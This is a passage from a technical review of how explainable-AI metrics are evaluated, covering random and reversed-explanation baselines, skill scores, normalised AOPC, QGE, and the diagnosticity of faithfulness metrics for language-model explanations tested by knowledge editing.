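| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 |

Scores below 0 mean the ruined explanations predict worse than the plain average. Selbæk and Hammer also added noise in steps, from 0.1 to 4 times each curve's spread. R² fell steadily for all four explainers and crossed 0 when the noise was between one and two times the spread.

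The steady fall is more informative than the collapse alone. A metric could separate intact explanations from pure noise and still give the same score to an intact explanation and a moderately damaged one. A graded test shows whether the score moves in the right direction at every step and how much damage it takes before the score visibly changes. The size of the total drop is less useful, since LIME's score drops least only because its curves are nearly flat and shuffling them does less harm.

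SHAP ranks first and LIME last, but this order needs some qualification. ALE and PDP differ by only 0.011, which is not statistically significant. Rescaling LIME's curves to fit the model raises its score from 0.540 to 0.762, so much of its problem is the size of its values. SHAP did slightly worse than PDP on each of five artificial datasets with independent features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that the sum of the PDP curves is the best possible additive summary when features are independent.

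Selbæk and Hammer also built curves from the model's outputs without using any explainer, by averaging the outputs within each group. After rescaling, these curves reached an average R² of 0.781, against 0.823 for SHAP and 0.805 for PDP. They scored higher than LIME, which reached 0.762 after the same rescaling, although Selbæk and Hammer conclude that this control loses to every explainer. The control is a much harder baseline to beat than random numbers, and compared with it, the differences between explainers are small.

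### Which metrics notice the damage

Selbæk and Hammer used the damaged explanations to test five established metrics and their own. The table shows how often each metric scored the intact explanation above the damaged one, where chance is 0.5. This measure is similar to diagnosticity, the probability that a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled values |
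|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| R² of the predictor | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

How well infidelity performs depends on the type of damage. It looks excellent when tested only with strong noise, but it scores the shuffled explanation better than the intact one about two thirds of the time. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that infidelity mostly responds to the sizes of the attributions, which shuffling preserves.

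Sparseness and Complexity usually give the damaged explanation the better score. Noise tends to inflate a few features, and both metrics give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features. Neither is presented as a measure of faithfulness, so the result is mainly a warning against treating a good score on them as a sign of a good explanation.

Faithfulness Correlation comes out best in Selbæk and Hammer's test, although it ranked explainers almost at random in the MetaQuantus benchmark. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Hedström and colleagues used the metric to order several real explainers on a single image with thousands of pixels. Selbæk and Hammer used it to tell an intact explanation from a damaged copy, with 200 cases at a time and tables of at most 57 columns.

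Max-Sensitivity does well partly because every kind of damage in this test makes the curves more jagged, and jagged curves produce unstable explanations. Flattening the curves would also destroy information but would improve the Max-Sensitivity score. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge a similar bias towards their own metric, which is computed from the curves they damaged.

### Flat fidelity on an overconfident model

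How well a metric separates a random explainer from better ones also depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues found a PGI gap between the random explainer and the best one of 0.015 for the logistic regression on German Credit and 0.164 for the neural network on Adult Income, using up to 1,000 test cases for each result.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, describe an extreme case. They audited SHAP and LIME on models that predict the level of malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. Their fidelity metric replaces the k top-ranked features with their averages:

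fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

A fidelity of 0.620 means that the prediction changed by 38%. The models use 83 features.

| Model and explainer | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 41 | k = 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |
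| Regularised network, SHAP | 0.947 | 0.856 | 0.806 | 0.803 |
| Regularised network, LIME | 0.977 | 0.942 | 0.852 | 0.802 |

XGBoost combines many small decision trees. Ralinirina and colleagues argue that the model is so confident that removing any features shifts its output by about the same amount, so fidelity doesn't separate good explanations from bad ones. They contrast it with a regularised network, trained to avoid overfitting, where fidelity under LIME falls from 0.977 to 0.802.

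That fall is weak evidence of discriminative power, because removing more features tends to change the prediction more, whatever their order. The difference between explainers at k = 3 is better evidence. It is 0.002 for XGBoost, 0.145 for the ordinary network and 0.030 for the regularised one. The difference clearly depends on the model, and regularising the network reduced it. The regularised XGBoost model's score also barely changed under SHAP, from 0.715 to 0.712.

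Ralinirina and colleagues also read the fidelity scores backwards. By their formula, a fidelity near 1 means that removing the top features hardly changed the prediction, but they take it to mean that the prediction shifted noticeably. LIME's 0.977 is therefore a poor result, since removing its three top features changed the output by only 2.3%.

The dataset also has only 253 records, with just three in one of the four classes, and the audit covers 30 test cases.

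The flat line for XGBoost may even mean that the explainers work well. If the model relies on only two or three features and both explainers rank them on top, removing those features has the full effect, and removing 79 more changes nothing. A random explainer, which the audit did not include, could show whether this is the case. Three features drawn at random from 83 would include any particular one only 3.6% of the time, so the random explainer's fidelity at k = 3 would be close to 1 if the model relies on a few features, but about 0.620 if any removal has the same effect.

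## Random and reversed explanations as a zero point for scores

A random explainer can also help people interpret a metric's scores. If pixel-flipping gives a heatmap 0.30 and random numbers 0.31 on the same photograph, the heatmap's ranking is hardly better than chance, even if 0.30 looks good by itself. For reference, researchers have used random explanations and the explanation under test with its ranking reversed.

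### Why a raw score is hard to read

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show the problem with two very simple models. Their metric works like pixel-flipping but averages the drop in the model's output over all the steps, so higher is better. Each model multiplies four features by fixed weights and adds up the results:

- Model A has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4.
- Model B has the weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

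When all four features equal 1, both models output 1, and the weights are the true attributions. Removing model A's features from largest weight to smallest lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. For model B, the total drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but model B's scores higher because the model relies on fewer features.

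With real models too, the highest attainable score depends on the model. Edin and colleagues tried every possible removal order on short Yelp reviews and found that the highest score was around 0.3 for one sentiment classifier and around 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first classifier and poor for the second. The limits also differ from review to review.

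Their remedy is to rescale each score by its own limits:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Perfect explanations of models A and B then both score 1. But finding the exact limits requires trying all N! orders of N features, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders. On a fast graphics processor, this search takes about a minute for a text of 100 features and about ten minutes for 512.

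Rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of explainers within a model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had compared models without rescaling.

A reference explanation is much cheaper, because the metric only has to score one more explanation.

### Skill scores in climate science

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, borrowed a solution from weather forecasting. Forecasters measure a forecast's skill by how far it improves on a simple reference forecast, as a share of the improvement that a perfect forecast would make. Applied to explanations, this gives

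skill = (score − random score) / (perfect score − random score)

A skill of 0 means no better than the random explanation, 1 means perfect, and a negative value means worse than random.

Suppose an explainer scores 0.4 on Local Lipschitz Estimate, where 0 is perfect, and the random explanation scores 4.0. The skill is (0.4 − 4.0) / (0 − 4.0) = 0.90. Suppose the same explainer scores 0.20 on Relevance Rank Accuracy, where 1 is perfect, and the random explanation scores 0.04. The skill is then (0.20 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or about 0.17. The raw scores are on different scales, but one can at least roughly compare the skills.

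Bommer and colleagues used the formula to compare explainers on two neural networks, one fully connected and one convolutional. Each network takes a map of one year's average temperatures around the world, from a climate simulation, and predicts the decade it comes from. The random explanation gives every point on the map a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

Robustness metrics run the explainer again on slightly altered inputs. Bommer and colleagues draw new random numbers for each run, so the random explanation is as unstable as possible. For the randomisation metrics, which give better scores to explanations that change, they keep the random numbers fixed. The best result on these metrics is a correlation near 0 between the old explanation and the new one, so newly drawn random numbers would give a useless explanation a nearly perfect score. With fixed numbers, the correlation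 is 1, the worst possible result, and the skill is 1 minus the explainer's correlation.

The exception makes sense, but it means that a skill of 0 refers to different explainers on different metrics, because the baseline is a worst case chosen for each family of metrics. For robustness, the baseline is an explainer that gives a different explanation every time, and for randomisation, it is one that always gives the same explanation.

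### What the climate comparison found

No explainer scored best on every measure. For the fully connected network, the most faithful explainers were Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z (a version of LRP that keeps both positive and negative contributions), with skills of up to 0.6. Gradient and its smoothed versions did worse on faithfulness but better on the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, where skills across all the explainers ranged from 0.58 to 0.99. Bommer and colleagues recommend first deciding which qualities matter for the task. They chose LRP-z for this network and suggested adding a gradient-based explainer to show other aspects of its decisions.

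Faithfulness and randomisation results were similar for the two networks, while robustness, complexity and localisation depended on which network they explained.

Skill scores make these results easier to compare, but they can hide differences between explainers. For the fully connected network, every explainer had a robustness skill between 0.85 and 0.93, and Bommer and colleagues describe these skills as similar. But a skill of 0.85 means an explainer has 15% of the random explanation's instability, and 0.93 means 7%, so the least stable explainer may be about twice as unstable as the most stable one. All the scores are near the top of the scale because the random explanation is so unstable. For the convolutional network, the robustness skills were lower overall and varied much more.

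A perfect score can also be impossible. One of the localisation metrics, Top-K Intersection, measured how many of the top 10% of points on the map fell inside a region of the North Atlantic. The top 10% of the map's 13,680 points is 1,368 points, but the region holds only about 600, so even an ideal explanation could not score above about 0.44, which corresponds to a skill of roughly 0.41. Bommer and colleagues call the localisation skills low and suspect a badly chosen region, but the highest skill they report for this metric in comparing the two networks is 0.33, which is most of the maximum. They may still be right about the region, because their other localisation metric, Relevance Rank Accuracy, has no such ceiling and also gave low skills.

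The Complexity metric compresses the scale in a similar way, because it measures entropy, which grows with the logarithm of the number of points. A random explanation of this map has an entropy of about 9.3. An explanation that spreads all its attribution evenly over one tenth of the points has an entropy of 7.2, which gives a skill of only 0.23. The low Complexity skills in the study therefore do not support Bommer and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations were nearly as diffuse as noise.

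An informative explainer can have a negative skill. Gradient and related methods had negative skills on Faithfulness Correlation, which would make them worse than random numbers. Bommer and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, since gradients measure sensitivity while the metric is designed to evaluate contributions. The reverse mismatch can make SHAP look bad on PGI.

For a single map and a single random score, the skill formula only shifts and rescales a metric's scores. It can't change which of two explainers scores better, so it can't fix a metric that ranks explainers badly.

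### An earlier use of random explanations

Comparisons with random explanations are older than the skill score. *IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) introduced Iterative Removal of Features, the metric that Klotz and colleagues later tested on satellite images. To show that it worked, Rieger and Hansen scored a real explainer and random removal on the same images, then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference between the paired scores could be due to chance. They preferred the metric that gave the strongest evidence against chance.

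On forty images, with Saliency as the explainer, Rieger and Hansen's metric gave a p-value of 0.0000036 when it replaced the removed regions with the dataset's average colour. Removing single pixels gave 0.043 with the same replacement. With black as the replacement, the p-values were 0.12 for their metric and 0.062 for single pixels. Rieger and Hansen write that all the p-values are below 0.05, but the two for black in their table are above it. Of the metrics they tested, theirs was the most sensitive with the average colour and the least sensitive with black.

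A t-test shows whether a difference from random exists, while a skill score shows how large it is.

Rieger and Hansen also included an edge detector, as Tomsett and colleagues did. For a network that classifies skin diseases, these were the scores, where higher is better:

| Explanation | IROF score | Points above random |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.2 | 0 |
| LIME | 23.2 | 4.0 |
| Saliency | 25.7 | 6.5 |
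| Integrated Gradients | 29.2 | 10.0 |
| Edge detector | 30.3 | 11.1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 33.0 | 13.8 |
| GradCAM | 35.2 | 16.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 35.3 | 16.1 |

Saliency looks useful when compared with a random explanation, but it scores worse than an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. A random explanation gives the score of a ranking that carries no information, but an explanation can beat that score by picking up the visible shapes in an image.

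### Subtracting the reversed explanation

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes a reference that comes from the explanation itself. Its Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is

QGE = score of the explanation − score of the same explanation with its ranking reversed

The paper's example is the attribution [0.1, −0.1, 9.0, 4.0]. From lowest to highest, the values belong to features 2, 1, 4 and 3. Reversing this ranking keeps the same four values but gives 9.0 to feature 2, 4.0 to feature 1, 0.1 to feature 4 and −0.1 to feature 3. The result is [4.0, 9.0, −0.1, 0.1].

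For the dog photograph from the first section, pixel-flipping gave 0.30 for removing the head, legs, grass and sky in that order, and 0.70 for the reverse order. Lower is better for this version of the metric, so the explanation's order scored 0.40 better than its reverse. If the reverse order had also scored 0.30, the difference would be 0, and the explanation's ranking would be no better than its opposite.

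*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Bluecher, 2024) applied a closely related idea to pixel-flipping before QGE. It combines the results of removing the most important pixels first and the least important pixels first. The combined measure ranked explainers consistently across 40 ways of replacing the removed pixels, whereas in many other studies the ranking changed with the replacement method. QGE extends the subtraction to other kinds of metric.

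Comparing an explanation's score with the score of its reversed version doesn't work for every metric. Sparseness and Complexity depend only on which values an attribution contains, and reversing the ranking keeps the same values, so the gap between the two scores is always exactly 0. Robustness metrics have a similar problem, because a reversed explanation should usually be about as stable as the original. But the paper leaves robustness and randomisation metrics out of its comparison because they score the explainer, not a single explanation.

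### How often the gap changes the order

A useful gap should preserve the metric's own ranking, so an explanation that scores better than another should also have a larger gap. *Evaluate with the Inverse* tested this on two small tabular datasets, with 10 and 9 features, by scoring every possible explanation of five inputs from each. Pixel-flipping scores depend only on the order of the features, so each input has 10! = 3,628,800 possible explanations in the first dataset and 9! = 362,880 in the second.

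The paper measures agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average τ between the original scores and the gaps was 0.70 for the larger set and 0.74 for the smaller one. A τ of 0.70 means 85% of pairs kept their order and 15% changed it.

The alternative, subtracting the average score of several random explanations, needed more than six of them to match QGE, which needs only one extra score. Agreement was also better among high-quality explanations, the ones people usually want to compare.

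However, the comparison depends on how one uses the random explanations. With a single random explanation, τ was about 0.50 on both datasets, the value expected if the experiment drew a new random explanation for every explanation it scored. Two explanations then swap ranks when their random references differ by more than their own scores do, in the direction that reverses their order. This happens a quarter of the time, so τ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

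Subtracting the score of one random explanation from the scores of all explanations of an input would shift them equally, so τ would be 1. This would need only one extra score per input, whereas QGE needs six to compare six explainers, one for each reversed explanation. Using six random explanations shared among the explainers would need as many extra scores as QGE and still never change the order. The position of the zero would be uncertain by about 0.08 on the larger dataset, where scores have a standard deviation of 0.19. QGE's published advantage therefore holds when each explanation gets its own random explanation, but disappears when the explainers share them.

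### Where the 15% comes from

Subtracting the reversed score can change how explanations rank only when features interact. If a model only adds up the contributions of its features, as models A and B do, the sum of an explanation's score and its reversed score is the same for every explanation. In model A this sum is 1.25, with the best order scoring 0.75 and its reverse 0.50. The gap between the two scores is then twice the original score minus 1.25, so it ranks explanations the same way the original score does.

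This rule fails when features interact. Another model from Edin and colleagues adds 0.7 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, and 0.3 if feature 3 or feature 4 is present. Within each pair, having one feature has the same effect as having both. The next table gives the average drop for each type of removal order, calculated from this definition. Higher scores are better.

| Removal order | Score | Reversed score | Gap |
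|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.425 | 0.325 | 0.100 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0.325 | 0.425 | −0.100 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.400 | 0.600 | −0.200 |

The order 3, 4, 1, 2 has a higher score than two of the others but the lowest gap. The order 1, 3, 4, 2 has the lowest score any order can get, but its gap of 0 suggests an average explanation. Gaps over all possible explanations centre on zero for any metric, because each explanation and its reverse have opposite gaps. The paper reports this centring as confirmation that zero means average quality, but this result can't show whether a particular explanation with a gap of 0 is average.

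Choosing explanations by the gap would therefore give a different result from the original metric in about one comparison out of seven. This is a loss only if the original ranking is better. The paper treats the original ranking as the standard, but there is a good argument for putting the order 3, 4, 1, 2 last, as the gap does, because that order ranks the less important pair of features first. Bluecher's result supports this argument, since the combined measure gave more consistent rankings than its two halves.

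Subtracting the reversed explanation's score changes what the metric measures. For removal metrics, the reversed score measures how far the output drops when the supposedly unimportant features are removed first. Subtracting it mixes comprehensiveness with sufficiency, two criteria that Shanklin and colleagues found can favour different explanations. A cautious user could rank explanations by the original score, which is needed to compute the difference anyway, and use the difference only to judge whether the top-ranked explanation is any good.

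### Images and other metrics

On larger datasets, *Evaluate with the Inverse* could not score every possible explanation, so it sampled 10,000 random explanations for each of 25 inputs. It reports how much QGE improves τ over subtracting the score of one new random explanation. That baseline has a τ of about 0.50, so adding 0.50 to the improvement gives an estimate of QGE's τ, which in turn gives an estimate of the share of pairs that change order.

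| Metric and data | Improvement in τ | Estimated τ | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping, ImageNet, blocks of 32×32 pixels | 0.108 to 0.150 | 0.61 to 0.65 | 18 to 20% |
| Pixel-flipping, ImageNet, single pixels | 0.016 to 0.040 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 23 to 24% |
| Faithfulness Correlation, ImageNet | 0.007 to 0.009 | 0.51 | 25% |
| Faithfulness Estimate, ImageNet | 0.368 to 0.397 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 5 to 7% |
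| Relevance Mass Accuracy, cMNIST | 0.501 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Top-K Intersection, cMNIST | 0.015 | 0.52 | 24% |

The ImageNet rows cover five networks for pixel-flipping and two for the other metrics. The improvement nearly vanishes when pixel-flipping removes single pixels. The paper presents this as evidence that QGE works better for better explanations, on the grounds that block-based explanations are of higher quality. Another possibility is that removing scattered pixels disrupts an image network like noise, whichever pixels are removed. The score would then depend little on the ranking, and the reversed score would carry little information about the original one.

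Faithfulness Correlation gains nothing from using a reversed explanation as the reference, because its scores vary so much from run to run. The reversed score is about as unrelated to the original as a random explanation's score would be. In the MetaQuantus benchmark, this metric ranked explainers on ImageNet almost at random, so there was little value in preserving its original ranking.

The two localisation metrics probably respond differently to reversal because Relevance Mass Accuracy uses all the attributions, while Top-K Intersection uses only the top-ranked pixels. Swapping high values for low ones moves about as much attribution out of the object's outline as the original ranking put inside it, so the reversed Relevance Mass Accuracy score mirrors the original. For Top-K Intersection, the top pixels of the reversed explanation are the bottom pixels of the original, and their positions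 are only weakly related to those of the original top pixels.

### The rise in the MetaQuantus score

The paper also ran MetaQuantus on three metrics, each with two references. The table gives the meta-consistency (MC) scores, averaged over the input and model tests.

| Data and network | Reference | Pixel-Flipping | Relevance Rank Accuracy | Relevance Mass Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMNIST, LeNet | One random explanation | 0.579 | 0.599 | 0.585 |
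| fMNIST, LeNet | Reversed explanation | 0.801 | 0.598 | 0.587 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | One random explanation | 0.634 | 0.594 | 0.596 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Reversed explanation | 0.849 | 0.568 | 0.619 |

The table compares QGE with subtracting a random explanation, which adds noise of its own. *Evaluate with the Inverse* describes this as a comparison with the original metrics and concludes that QGE improves reliability across the metrics it tested. In the original benchmark, plain Pixel-Flipping scored 0.611 on fMNIST and 0.698 on ImageNet. Those scores come from a different set of explainers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that QGE's gain over the plain metric is closer to 0.15–0.19 than to the 0.22 in the table.

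The localisation metrics hardly changed. Relevance Rank Accuracy fell from 0.594 to 0.568 on ImageNet, and the paper reports that the effect on localisation is not statistically significant. The improvement was therefore shown only for Pixel-Flipping.

The largest part of that improvement was in how often scores get worse after disruption, which may be largely due to how the gap is calculated. Disruption often pushes the probability of the original class close to 0, so the order in which pixel-flipping removes pixels can make little difference. The explanation and its reverse then get nearly the same score, and the gap shrinks towards 0, which counts as worse. A plain score doesn't have this tendency, because its value under disruption depends on where the curve starts.

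The score has the advantage of going to a known value, which means "no information", when a network no longer responds to the features that an explanation ranks. But MetaQuantus does not test whether the gap works better for choosing between two explanations of an intact network.

### What zero means, and what it leaves out

A random explanation is uninformative, while a reversed explanation is wrong if the original is right, random if the original is random, and good if the original is badly wrong. The reversed reference therefore changes with the explanation under test. The gap between an explanation's score and the score of its reverse is usually wider than the explanation's distance from the random score. In model A, the true attribution scores 0.75, the average random order scores 0.625 and the reversed attribution scores 0.50, so the gap is 0.25 and the distance from random is 0.125.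 The two measures are on different scales, so a gap from one study is not comparable with a distance from random in another.

For images, a reversed heatmap has the practical advantage of keeping the original's shapes, with the high and low areas exchanged, so removing pixels in either order removes connected regions. Removing pixels in random order leaves specks all over the image, and the network may react to the specks themselves. An explainer compared with a random order could therefore look good or bad for reasons unrelated to its ranking.

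Subtracting the score of a random or reversed explanation doesn't show how large the gap could have been. *Evaluate with the Inverse* gives an extreme case by repeating the exhaustive test on networks with little or no training. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores over all possible explanations.

| Network | Accuracy, 10 features | Spread of scores | Accuracy, 9 features | Spread of scores |
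|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.99 | 0.191 | 0.77 | 0.198 |
| Partly trained | 0.75 | 0.105 | 0.60 | 0.168 |
| Untrained | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.007 |

An untrained network has random weights, so its output probably barely changes when features are removed. The order of removal then makes almost no difference, and the best possible explanation scores nearly the same as the worst. A score gap of 0.002 may be among the largest possible on such a network but would be negligible on the fully trained one.

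Rescaling by the highest and lowest possible scores, as Edin and colleagues do, solves the problem for trained models but creates a new one for untrained networks. It would stretch differences of a few thousandths to fill the range from 0 to 1, so some explanation of an untrained network would score a perfect 1. That explanation might correctly describe which features change the output most, but the network has learned nothing worth explaining. Reporting the spread of the original scores next to the rescaled score would show how small the differences were.

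## Faithful and unfaithful explanations made by editing a language model

Reversing or shuffling an attribution's numbers easily spoils it, but it is harder to spoil an explanation in words, the kind large language models usually give for their answers. To test metrics for these explanations, researchers need pairs in which they know which explanation is more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make such pairs in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing a fact that a model relies on.

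### Diagnosticity

The test uses a measure from Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They define the diagnosticity of a metric F as

D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

where u and v are two explanations of the same output. In practice, one collects many pairs and counts how often the metric prefers the faithful explanation. Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as half a success. If a metric prefers the faithful explanation in six pairs out of ten, ties in two and prefers the unfaithful one in two, its diagnosticity is (6 + 0.5 × 2) / 10 = 0.7. Random scores average 0.5, and a metric far below 0.5 is consistently wrong.

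Chan and colleagues tested six metrics on attributions for text classifiers. They paired attributions from real explainers, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, with attributions that gave each word a random number, and treated the real explainer's as the more faithful. They could not be certain that this was true of every pair, but they proved that if it is true of each pair with a probability above 0.95, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than 0.05. Comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity, averaging 0.77 on the language model BERT.

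Some metrics fail even the easy test of beating random numbers. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports average diagnosticities of 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency.

Random numbers also have no good equivalent in words. A metric could reject a string of random words just because it is gibberish, and a fluent sentence chosen at random might happen to describe the model correctly.

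### Two models that differ in one fact

Knowledge editing is a set of techniques for changing single facts in a language model while leaving the rest of its knowledge alone. Zaman and Srivastava illustrate their use of it with the question "Is Paris the capital of France?":

1. Edit one copy of the model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy so that it treats London as the capital.
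2. Ask both copies the question. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to match each copy. Both start with "No", followed by the reason, which is that the capital is Berlin for the first copy and London for the second.
4. Give both explanations to the Berlin copy and score each one with the metric under test.

The metric gets the pair right if the Berlin explanation scores higher. The answer is the same in both explanations, so the metric can't use it to tell them apart. Causal diagnosticity is diagnosticity measured over many such pairs.

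One of the metrics, Filler Tokens, replaces the explanation with dots and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer drops. Suppose the Berlin copy gives "No" a probability of 0.95 with the Berlin explanation, 0.80 with the London one and 0.60 with the dots. The Berlin explanation then scores 0.35 and the London one 0.20, so the metric correctly ranks the Berlin explanation as more faithful.

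Zaman and Srivastava use two editing methods. In-context editing (ICE) leaves the model's weights alone and puts the new fact at the start of the prompt, with an instruction to use it. MEMIT locates the layers that store a fact and changes their weights. ICE is the main method, because MEMIT needs tuning for each model and accepts only simple statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object.

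### The tasks and the metrics

There are four tasks, in rough order of difficulty:

- FactCheck asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" One copy of the model learns that she is a lawyer and the other that she is a researcher.
- Analogy asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". Both copies learn that Paris is in France, but one also learns that the capital is Lyon. Only the explanation that relies on Paris being a city in France is faithful to that copy.
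- Object Counting asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. One copy learns that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, so the answer remains 2.
- Multi-hop Reasoning uses questions that take several steps, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. The copies learn that Baldwin has three children or four, and Eastwood has seven in both.

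Analogy and Object Counting have 1,000 questions each and Multi-hop Reasoning has 200. The models are Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, both small by current standards.

Some metrics apply to explanations that a model gives after its answer, which researchers call post-hoc explanations. Others apply to a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before answering:

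- Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer.
- CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It works for both kinds of explanation.
- Early Answering keeps only the first third of the reasoning.
- Adding Mistakes swaps a word for its opposite.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should leave the answer alone.
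- Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with dots.

The last four come from earlier work that recorded only whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava instead score the change in the model's confidence, p − p′, where p is the probability of the chosen answer with the original reasoning and p′ its probability with the altered reasoning. For Paraphrasing, the score is 1 − (p − p′).

### Scores against chance

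This table gives the diagnosticity of each metric under ICE, with one row for each task and model.

| Task and model | CC-SHAP, post-hoc | Simulatability, post-hoc | Early Answering | Filler Tokens | Adding Mistakes | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck, Qwen | 0.554 | 0.501 | 0.756 | 0.828 | 0.534 | 0.556 | 0.559 |
| FactCheck, Gemma | 0.540 | 0.507 | 0.838 | 0.893 | 0.427 | 0.525 | 0.598 |
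| Analogy, Qwen | 0.345 | 0.501 | 0.534 | 0.561 | 0.590 | 0.535 | 0.318 |
| Analogy, Gemma | 0.898 | 0.501 | 0.859 | 0.810 | 0.639 | 0.430 | 0.939 |
| Object Counting, Qwen | 0.551 | 0.499 | 0.566 | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.425 | 0.539 |
| Object Counting, Gemma | 0.466 | 0.500 | 0.724 | 0.843 | 0.579 | 0.385 | 0.506 |
| Multi-hop, Qwen | 0.438 | 0.502 | 0.468 | 0.682 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.442 |
| Multi-hop, Gemma | 0.658 | 0.512 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.402 | 0.525 | 0.488 |

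Filler Tokens is the only metric significantly above 0.5 in all eight rows. It wins 29 of its 32 comparisons with the other four chain-of-thought metrics, while Early Answering wins 18, Adding Mistakes 13, CC-SHAP 12 and Paraphrasing 8. On Multi-hop Reasoning, no other chain-of-thought metric beats chance, probably because the two explanations in a pair share most of their words.

Simulatability stays near 0.5 because the smaller model usually predicts the same answer from both explanations, so almost every pair is a tie. The other metrics have the same weakness if they record only whether the answer changed. Four of them alter the reasoning, and with Qwen the yes-or-no versions of these four score between 0.444 and 0.571 on every task. Filler Tokens drops from 0.828 to 0.500 on FactCheck.

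Newer work still uses the yes-or-no version. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning more faithful, reports the share of 500 answers that change when dots replace the reasoning. An average over 500 questions can carry information that a single comparison lacks, so the low diagnosticity doesn't invalidate this use. Low diagnosticity is a bigger problem for *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which uses Filler Tokens to classify individual pieces of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. That paper replaces all the reasoning with a single set of three dots because Zaman and Srivastava found this variant more reliable. But they measured the improvement on the confidence version, whereas the paper records only whether the answer changed.

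### How the scoring rules changed the conclusion

The first version of the study, from February 2025, counted ties as failures and ignored the direction of a change in confidence. In that version, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics often fail to beat chance and that Paraphrasing is the most reliable. In the published version, Paraphrasing has the fewest wins of the chain-of-thought metrics. For Gemma on FactCheck, Filler Tokens scored 0.280 in the first version and 0.893 in the second.

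The new rules are better. Under the old tie rule, a metric that always returned the same number would have scored 0, although it is no worse than random guessing. The direction of the change in confidence also matters, since an explanation hardly supports an answer if the model becomes more confident when dots replace it. Still, a reversal this large makes a published diagnosticity hard to interpret without the scoring rules.

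The choice of model matters as well. Zaman and Srivastava repeated part of the test on three sizes of Qwen2.5, all in versions trained to follow instructions:

| Filler Tokens | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.578 | 0.934 | 0.663 | 0.640 |
| 32 billion | 0.692 | 0.358 | 0.942 | 0.500 |
| 72 billion | 0.538 | 0.218 | 0.903 | 0.678 |

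The scores show no clear trend with model size. The smallest model's scores also differ greatly from those of the Qwen model of the same size in the main experiment, which were 0.828 on FactCheck and 0.561 on Analogy. Extra training in following instructions was apparently enough to change which task the metric handled well.

### Whether the edit worked

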